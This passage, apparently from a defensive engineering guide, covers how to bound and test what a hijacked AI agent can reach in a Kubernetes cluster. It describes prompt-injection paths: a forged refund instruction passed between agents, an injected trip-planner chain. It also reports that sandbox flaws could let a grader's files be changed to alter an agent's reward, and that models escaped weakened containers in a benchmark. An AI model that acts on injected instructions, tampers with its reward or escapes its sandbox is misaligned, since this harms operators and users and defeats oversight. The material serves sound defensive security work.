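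The operator also has to look for indirect ways to write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of an agent that can't delete a backup snapshot but can use a service that issues credentials to someone who can.

#### Time and rate limits

The graph shows that an attacker can read customer records, but not how many they can read before someone stops them. For a tool with a rate limit, the upper bound is:

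```
records exposed ≤ calls per minute × records per call × minutes until cut off
```

Suppose the gateway lets the agent call the database tool 10 times a minute, each call returns one record, and the operator takes 30 minutes to notice and cut the agent off. The attacker gets at most 300 records. If each call returned 100 records, the attacker could get 30,000.

The bound holds only if the limit covers all the agent's sessions together, since an attacker might otherwise start more sessions. It also fails if the attacker takes over the gateway that enforces the limit. Rate limits hardly help when a single call can do the damage, such as one that scales the checkout service to zero.

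*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines blast radius as what a mistake or compromise can affect before the next authorization decision. Requiring approval shortens that period. Under this definition, a tool that needs a person's approval for each call is outside the blast radius until someone approves a call.

### When an agent delegates

If the support agent hands part of a ticket to a second agent, the second agent shouldn't be able to reach more than the support agent could. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain includes a proof that it can't.

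The delegation chain runs from the person who starts the task to an agent, then to its sub-agent, and so on. Each member has a scope, which lists the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use. When a member delegates, the infrastructure computes the new scope as the intersection of the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role. Any prohibited combinations carry over to the new scope.

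Each member also has a budget. Its six ceilings limit the length of the chain, the total harm score, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains and computing cost. The blast radius uses the ceiling on the total harm score:

```
BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ) }

pᵢ               the member at position i in the chain
R(S(pᵢ))         the resources in its scope
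blast(r)         the harm score of resource r
β_max(pᵢ)        its ceiling
β_consumed(pᵢ)   how much of the budget the chain has used by this point
```

In words, an agent can reach the resources in its scope whose harm score fits into what is left of its budget. The theorem is that `BR_max(pᵢ) ⊆ BR_max(pᵢ₋₁)` for every member of the chain, so reach never grows with delegation. The proof goes like this:

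1. The sub-agent's scope is an intersection that includes its parent's scope, so it contains no resource that the parent's lacks.
2. The sub-agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's.
3. The sub-agent inherits everything its parent has already used, so its own consumption is at least as high.
4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that the sub-agent has no more budget left than its parent. Any resource that fits into the sub-agent's remaining budget also fits into the parent's.
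5. Every resource in the sub-agent's blast radius is therefore in its parent's too. The same argument applies at each further step of the chain.

Step 3 is essential because without it a hijacked agent could escape its limit by delegating. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.5. It can still open a shared document, at 0.40, but not a customer record, at 0.72. A sub-agent with the same ceiling and nothing used could open the customer record. If the sub-agent inherits the parent's consumption, it has at most 0.5 left. Muruaga's default also cuts the ceiling to 70% at each delegation, which leaves 0.2, enough only for the calendar entry.

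The theorem covers a single chain of delegation. If the parent starts two sub-agents at once, each inherits the 0.5 already used and has up to 0.5 left. Unless the two share a running total, they could together use twice what the parent had left. If the parent keeps using its budget after delegating, the sub-agent's total must also be updated.

Muruaga tested 99 delegation scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, and all gave the expected result. Since Muruaga wrote both the scenarios and the software, the tests are better evidence that the code follows the model than that the model covers real attacks. The theorem also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every step, so a careless configuration could satisfy it without containing much.

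The blast radius, as defined, includes only resources named in the scope. If the scope names a code runner with open egress, the blast radius includes the code runner but not the payments service that a script running there could contact. An operator should therefore run the reach algorithm first, then score the code runner by everything reachable from it.

A hijacked sub-agent can also send text to its parent. If the parent follows instructions in that text, the attacker can use the parent's wider scope, even if the sub-agent stays within its own.

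### Agents that influence one another

One agent can influence another without delegating to it, by writing something the other reads. Suppose the example cluster also has a billing agent that reads tickets and can issue refunds through the payments service. The support agent has no connection to the payments service, but it can write replies in tickets. An attacker who hijacks the support agent could write "the customer is owed a refund of €900" in a ticket and wait for the billing agent to act. This brings the payments service into reach and raises the total from 7 to 8.

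*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) represents this kind of influence as a graph. Two agents are connected if one can write to a resource that the other can read, or if they can message each other. A shared resource gives the writer influence over the reader. Messaging gives influence in both directions, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends back results, which may contain an injection.

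Not every meeting becomes an edge, because Parisel keeps only those between agents whose permissions span enough of the company. He arranges the company's resources in a tree and calculates the distance between two different resources as:

```
distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as depth 0. The multiplier runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Before applying the multiplier, two resources that share only the company are 1/2 apart, and each further level they share divides the distance by four.

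For agents that share a resource, the strength of influence is the greatest distance between anything the writer can write and anything the reader can read. For agents that exchange messages, the calculation includes all their permissions. The graph includes an edge between two agents if this strength reaches a threshold that the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do itself, plus everything that may be done by the agents it can influence directly or through others.

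In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests a release and another approves it. The requesting agent writes to a review queue that the approving agent reads. The requesting agent can also write a market-risk report in finance, and the approving agent can read a deployment policy in engineering. The distance between these is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22, which just meets the threshold. The graph therefore has an edge from the requesting agent to the approving agent.

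Parisel calls this decision manipulation. Both agents would pass a review of their individual permissions, because neither exceeds his limit of 0.5 for a single agent. To detect collusion, he also checks whether an approving agent can influence the agent whose access it approves, and whether influence links two domains the company wants to keep apart.

The calculation takes little computing, so it can be repeated whenever permissions change. For 100 agents with 50 permissions each, it requires at most about 25 million comparisons.

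The threshold is a weakness because it depends on distance in the company's structure rather than on harm. If everything the support and billing agents write and read belonged to one department at depth 2, the strength of influence could be at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. The threshold in Parisel's example would remove that edge, so the calculation would miss the fraudulent refund. A small company could set the threshold to zero and review every meeting.

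The distance also doesn't account for what an agent does to a resource, so the distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero. The model doesn't represent time or order, so it may report paths that no real sequence of events could follow, or miss some that could occur. Parisel presents the results as a reason to review a configuration, not as proof of an attack path. He tests the method only on an invented company, so how many false alarms it would produce in a real one is unknown.

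A record of what agents sent each other would help separate actual influence from theoretical influence. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a graph for this kind of audit. In one scenario, an auditor traces a forged instruction from one agent's system prompt to another agent, which then sends emails without the user's confirmation.

### Attack graphs and vulnerability scores

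Security teams have long used attack graphs, which show how an attacker could combine several weaknesses to reach a goal. MulVAL, an open-source tool, generates them from facts about a network and rules for what an attacker can do. One step of the reach algorithm would look like this in its notation:

```
canUse(X) :- canUse(Y), actsFor(Y, X).
```

The attacker can use X if they can use some Y that acts on X on behalf of its callers. MulVAL, like the reach algorithm, applies all its rules repeatedly until they produce nothing new.

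Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made of several agents. They added facts for which agents take user input, which pass data to each other, which contact the internet, and which language model each agent runs on. They also started a database of known attacks on particular models, with success rates where available.

One of ATAG's two case studies is a trip planner with three agents. An attacker adds an instruction to the travel request, telling the planner to prefer a certain website. The agent that chooses the city passes the instruction on, the research agent reads hidden instructions on the site, and the agent that writes the itinerary sends the traveler to a dangerous place. ATAG's graph shows each step and the facts that make it possible.

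Each step in the graph requires a vulnerability listed for that agent's model. If the database doesn't list one, the graph shows no path through that agent, even though the model may be just as easy to hijack. At publication the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks, so most models released since then would look safe. An operator who assumes the attacker already controls the agent could drop this condition from the rules and treat every agent as vulnerable.

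ATAG scores an agent's risk by multiplying its number of interactions by the attack success rate. The number of interactions is a poor measure of harm, because an agent that exchanges harmless messages with ten others would score higher than one whose only connection is to the payments service. The model's facts can list an agent's tools, but the rules printed in the paper never use that list, and the model doesn't represent credentials or network policies.

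The case studies show that ATAG can reproduce attacks its developers wrote rules for, but they provide little evidence that it would find an unexpected attack path in someone else's system.

The scanner agent-bom (unrelated to the Agent-BOM audit graph above) starts from known flaws in software rather than in models. Its *Blast Radius* describes how it takes a CVE, the public identifier of a flaw, and finds the affected package. The scanner then traces which MCP servers use the package, which agents connect to those servers, and which credentials and tools an attacker would gain.

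The result is a score from 0 to 10 that combines the flaw's severity, the estimated probability that someone will exploit it, whether anyone is known to have done so, the number of affected agents, the number of exposed credentials and the range of tools. A separate command starts from one compromised server and finds others that an attacker could reach through shared agents.

This is useful for deciding what to patch. If two tool servers have equally severe flaws, it makes sense to start with the one that ten agents use. But a malicious ticket has no CVE, so a fully patched cluster could get a clean report even though a hijacked agent could still reach all 14 items. The score also counts credentials regardless of what each one opens, so five read-only passwords could count for more than one administrator's password.

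The page doesn't explain how agent-bom weighs the factors, and the chain it describes leaves out network policies and gateway rules. In the example cluster, agent-bom would presumably give the code runner the same score whether its egress was open or fully blocked.

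## Checking the calculation against a running system

The reach algorithm calculates what the configuration should allow. Actual reach can be larger, because a network plugin may not enforce a policy, a pod may have a misleading label, or a node may start an ordinary container where the operator expected gVisor. Trying the connections from inside running pods is the most direct way to find such differences.

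### A label without a rule

Amazon's sandbox service *Sandman* runs code as root, written by agents in training, in ordinary containers on a shared Kubernetes cluster. Its service account can't create network policies. Instead, a component called the provider starts each pod with an init container, which can install packet-filter rules that block all outgoing traffic except replies and loopback. A label on the pod marks its outgoing traffic as denied.

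In a live check, all six test pods with that label reached the internet. Only a patched version of the provider installed the rules, so these pods had the label but not the rules. The 2,540 pods already in the namespace with the same label did have the rules, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem. An operator who relied on the label and entered "no egress" into the reach algorithm would have got the wrong answer for the six test pods.

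The provider now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. Amazon's team then confirmed with TCP and DNS tests that the rules worked.

Even where the egress rules worked, an unrelated pod could still run commands in the sandboxes, because the program that executes commands there didn't check who was calling it. An attacker could have used this to change files in a pod that grades an agent's work, and so change the agent's reward.

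Amazon's team made two repairs. Each sandbox now has its own token, which callers must include in every request except health checks. A second init container installs rules that let only the training job's pods and the node reach the program's port. In a later validation run, all 891 grading pods that the service's pool created had the token and both sets of rules. The team had seen no sign that anyone exploited the vulnerability before the repairs, but it didn't audit for this, and the program kept no log of requests.

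The team also found that pods without the outgoing rules could get access tokens from the metadata service. The team chose not to test whether those tokens led to the node's credentials. The outgoing rules block this route, but other pods on the cluster remain exposed because the team didn't change the underlying cloud setting.

With both sets of rules, the median time to create a sandbox rose from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds when one client created them one after another. In a burst of 10,000 requests, the last sandbox became usable after 315 seconds with the rules, compared with 237 to 282 seconds in three bursts without them. The extra 1.5 seconds seems acceptable for a sandbox that works on a ticket for several minutes.

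These results come from one cluster, and the team tested only its own pods. The team doesn't claim to protect against a malicious neighbor on the same node. Operators who use gVisor can't copy the rules unchanged, because gVisor only partly supports the packet filter the rules need.

### Probing from inside the pod

A probe is a short program that tries to open a connection and records the result. It should run in the agent's pod or in a copy with the same namespace, labels, service account and runtime, because a policy that selects the agent's pod may not select a generic test pod.

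A failed connection is harder to interpret than a successful one:

| Result | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| The connection opens | Nothing blocked it |
| The other end refuses the connection | The plugin rejected it, or it arrived at a machine where nothing listens on that port |
| No answer | The plugin dropped the packet, or the destination is down |
| The name doesn't resolve | The probe never tried to connect |

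A failed connection is good evidence of a working policy only if a permitted pod can reach the same destination at about the same time. For example, an operator testing whether the agent can connect to the database server should also try connecting from the gateway, which is permitted to reach it. If both attempts fail, the database server may be down.

For destinations on the internet, the operator should run a test server outside the cluster and check what arrives there. This matters most for UDP and ping, because a packet can carry data out even if no reply comes back. *Silent Egress* (2026), which measures how hidden instructions make agents leak data, also counts leaks by the requests that reach a collecting server.

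DNS needs a similar test. The operator can look up a random name under a domain the company owns, then check whether the query reached that domain's name server. An error inside the pod doesn't show that the query was blocked, because the resolver may have forwarded it before returning the error.

The plugin enforces policies separately on each node, so a probe on one node can't rule out a fault on another. Running a copy of the probe on every node that may host the agent solves this. Each copy should try both IPv4 and IPv6 if the cluster uses both.

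### Tests for the example cluster

These tests cover the example cluster in its best state, where the gateway permits only the ticket and document tools:

| Run from | Attempt | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Connect to the gateway and the model endpoint | Both open | The agent can't do its job |
| Agent | Look up a name under the company's test domain | No query arrives | Data can leave through lookups |
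| Agent | Connect to each tool server and store | All fail | The agent can bypass the gateway |
| Agent | Connect to the API server, metadata service and payments service | All fail | The agent has unintended direct reach |
| Agent | Send TCP, UDP and ping packets to the outside test server | Nothing arrives | Data can leave directly |
| Agent | Ask the gateway for `get_customer` | The gateway refuses | The gateway's rules are too broad |
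| Gateway | Connect to each tool server | All open | Failures from the agent prove little |
| Code runner | Connect to each of the other items | All fail | Scripts have their own way out |
| Payments service | Connect to the agent, gateway, tool servers and stores | All fail | Unrelated pods can get in |
| Code runner | Run `uname -a` | gVisor's kernel version | Scripts share the host kernel |

Operators can easily forget the payments service because it has nothing to do with the agent, but its test would catch the kind of fault that let an unrelated pod run commands in Amazon's sandboxes.

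Nearly all of these tests measure direct reach, because a connection test can't show what a permitted service will do on the agent's behalf. The `get_customer` test checks one path through the gateway.

To look for missing edges in the graph, the operator can put an invented customer record in the customer database and then call every permitted tool with the agent's own identity. The record shouldn't appear in any result. If a document search returns it, perhaps because a colleague saved a database export among the internal documents, the graph is missing an edge. For tools that change things, the operator needs a test copy of the service, because a test that scaled the real checkout service to zero would cause an outage.

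Probes can't replace the calculation, because they test only the paths someone thought to try. But each surprising result shows which assumption in the calculation was wrong.

### Confirming the runtime and other settings

`uname -a` is a reasonable check in a new pod, but once untrusted code has run there, it may have tampered with the `uname` program. The container runtime on the node records how it started each pod, so an operator can check that record for `runsc` without relying on anything inside the pod.

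*Sandman* extends the in-pod check to other settings. Before a pod grades an agent's work, a probe compares its outgoing network access, processor and memory limits, user identity, time limit and a few other settings with the declared values. Across 7,514 stored readings, it found 116 memory mismatches (8 GiB versus 16 GiB) on 85 pods. The probe can't verify settings that are undeclared or that it can't read.

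Amazon's team also gave the probe wrong values for the time limit and for a setting that controls randomness in Python, and it rejected them on all 240 pods. An operator should check network tests the same way, because a test that has never failed might be unable to fail. For example, the operator could briefly open a forbidden connection in a test namespace and check that the network test reports it.

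Mistakes in these settings matter more as models improve. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench, on which models from several companies escaped deliberately weakened containers through known weaknesses and misconfigurations. Newer models were tested within two months, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark. These results are a good reason not to rely on an agent overlooking a mistake, although they don't give the probability of an escape from a well-defended production system.

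### Repeating the tests after every change

Operators should repeat the tests whenever someone changes a policy, label, gateway rule, network plugin, node image or runtime. For example, upgrading Calico to the version that drops the older cluster-wide policies could open connections without anyone editing a rule. Scheduled runs are also worthwhile, because some changes happen outside the operator's control.

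The permitted connections need testing too. GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026) describes an incident in which GitLab changed the default configuration and agent workflows could no longer start in new or uncustomized projects with the sandbox turned on. The sandbox's egress proxy didn't support upgrades to WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. A probe that only opened a TCP connection would probably have missed this, so the test should use the same protocol as the agent.

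One security measure can also break another. GitLab's *fix* addresses a setup command that failed on a hardened image because it tried to create a directory for the sandbox under `/opt`, and that image doesn't run as root. GitLab moved the directory to `/var/tmp`, where any user can create one.

Blocking traffic can also change a task's result without causing an obvious failure. Amazon's team tested the 500 reference patches in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, under different conditions. A reference patch is a known correct solution, so its verdict should stay the same. The verdict changed for 15 patches, in 11 cases because outgoing traffic was blocked. An agent could therefore write a correct fix and still fail because the network rules blocked something the test needed.

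Before training starts, the service now checks each task under the job's own conditions. The reference patch has to pass, and an empty patch has to fail. The empty patch passed on two tasks, so an agent that did no work would have passed those tests. Someone who tightens egress in production can run a similar check using a few completed tickets with known correct answers.

### Failing open and failing closed

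A control that is missing or broken fails open if the workload runs without it, and fails closed if the workload stops. GitLab's agent platform can fail either way.

The platform runs workflows inside Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, a program that restricts files and network connections. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if this program is missing or can't create the sandbox, the workflow runs without it by default and the job log shows a warning. The network settings, including any allowlist, then have no effect, so the workflow can contact any destination its machine can reach.

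An older version of GitLab's page describes the fallback without an exception. Administrators can now select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. Individual projects can't turn off this requirement in their configuration file.

The stricter setting checks for a command called `srt` inside the job, but a project with its own image or setup script controls which program has that name. GitLab therefore says the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. According to GitLab's security guidance, the setup script also runs outside the sandbox, with an access token of the user who started the workflow. Someone who can edit a project's configuration can therefore run commands with another user's token, even if the agent later starts in a working sandbox.

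GitLab also recommends restricting outgoing traffic with a firewall on the machine or a NetworkPolicy for the job's pods. This is good advice with either setting, because these controls run outside the job and the project can't replace them.

Failing open makes some sense for a company that is adding a sandbox to thousands of existing projects, many with images that don't support it. Stopping all of those at once would probably lead people to turn the sandbox off. But failing open is a poor permanent default for an agent that reads text from strangers, because a warning in a job log doesn't help if nobody reads it.

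#### Refusing to start the agent

In the example cluster, the init container that waits for the gateway can also run the connection tests. It shares the pod's network, so the same policies apply to it. This Python script would be enough for the main destinations:

```python
import socket, sys, time

MUST_OPEN = [("gateway.gateway", 8080), ("10.20.0.5", 443)]
MUST_FAIL = [("database-server.tools", 8080),
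             ("customer-database.data", 5432),
             ("payments.payments", 443),
             ("kubernetes.default", 443),    # API server
             ("169.254.169.254", 80),        # metadata service
             ("198.51.100.4", 443)]          # outside test server

def connects(address):
    try:
        socket.create_connection(address, timeout=3).close()
        return True
    except OSError:
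        return False

for address in MUST_OPEN:
    while not connects(address):
        time.sleep(1)

for address in MUST_FAIL:
    if connects(address):
        sys.exit(f"{address} should not be reachable")
```

The script waits for the gateway first, which confirms that DNS works. Without DNS, the script couldn't look up the database server, and the failed lookup would count as a blocked connection. The script retries permitted connections, but a single successful connection to a forbidden destination stops the pod.

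When the script exits with an error, Kubernetes doesn't start the agent's container. Under the usual restart policy it runs the init container again, so the agent can start once someone has repaired the fault. If the gateway is down, the script waits indefinitely. This does no harm, because the agent couldn't work without the gateway.

The script treats every failed connection as blocked, including one to a service that is down. The scheduled tests from permitted pods have to catch that case. Anyone who can edit the pod's specification can remove the init container, much as a GitLab project can substitute its own `srt`. An admission policy that requires the init container, with an exact image digest and command, would prevent this.

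A check at startup can't detect a policy that someone loosens an hour later. If a scheduled probe finds a forbidden connection open, the safest response is to shut down the affected agents automatically. The operator could require a second probe on the same node to confirm the result, so that one faulty probe doesn't stop all work. For an agent that can read customer records, an occasional false alarm is better than leaving the connection open overnight.

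### Measuring the damage an attack does

Connection tests can't show what a hijacked agent does with the tools it is allowed to use. The usual way to test this is to attack the agent many times and report the share of attacks that succeed, but in that figure a misleading draft email and a deleted customer database count equally.

*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that also measures the damage. Its attacks include instructions hidden in content, malicious tool descriptions, tools that imitate other tools, and instructions passed from one agent to another. The current version has test environments for email, documents, code repositories and a registry of MCP tools. Environments for calendars, customer-management systems and ordinary file systems exist only as specifications.

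DamageFlow compares the state of the environment before and after an attack. It scores the changes that tool calls made, so an agent's claim that it refused an instruction doesn't affect the result. The Blast Radius Score combines the sensitivity of the affected resource, the impact of the action, how far the effects spread and the cost of recovery.

In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents had the same attack success rate, 20%, but one's Blast Radius Score was 89 times the other's. If each scenario ran once, at most 16 attacks succeeded against either agent, so a few severe ones could account for most of the gap. The ratio also depends on how the score weights different kinds of harm. The pilot is convincing evidence that attacks can succeed equally often against two agents and do very different amounts of damage, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be in production.

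The same paper proposes a defense called BlastGuard, which derives a narrow set of permissions from the user's request and tracks which text came from untrusted sources. Before a call can change anything, BlastGuard tries it without committing the change, checks it against the policy and records how to undo it. In the pilot, it reduced unauthorized damage while retaining 87.5% utility on ordinary tasks. The same team designed the attacks, the score and the defense, so tests by others would be stronger evidence.

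Other benchmarks also measure an attack's severity separately from whether it succeeds. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), which tests agents that analyze databases, records the broadest unauthorized effect of each attempt to hijack an agent. *DREAM* (2025) subtracts the average impact of attacks from 100, so an agent that reveals only harmless information scores better than one that leaks sensitive data.

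An operator can run a small version of this test on a copy of the example cluster. They file a ticket with a hidden instruction, let the agent handle it, and compare the stores and the outgoing replies with what the ticket should have changed. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes safeguards that make such a test more trustworthy:

- The test stops if the hidden instruction isn't where the agent should find it. Otherwise, a spelling mistake in a file name could look like a successful defense.
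- The condition for a successful attack includes the call's arguments, so that a legitimate database query doesn't count as an attack.
- The test also records whether the agent completed the real task, which distinguishes a defense that stops the attack from one that stops the agent from working at all.

The results depend on the model and the attacks. If the hijacked agent affects only two of the seven items in its calculated reach, a better attack might still affect the other five, so the operator shouldn't lower the total. If the agent affects an item outside those seven, the calculation is wrong and the operator needs to find the missing edge.
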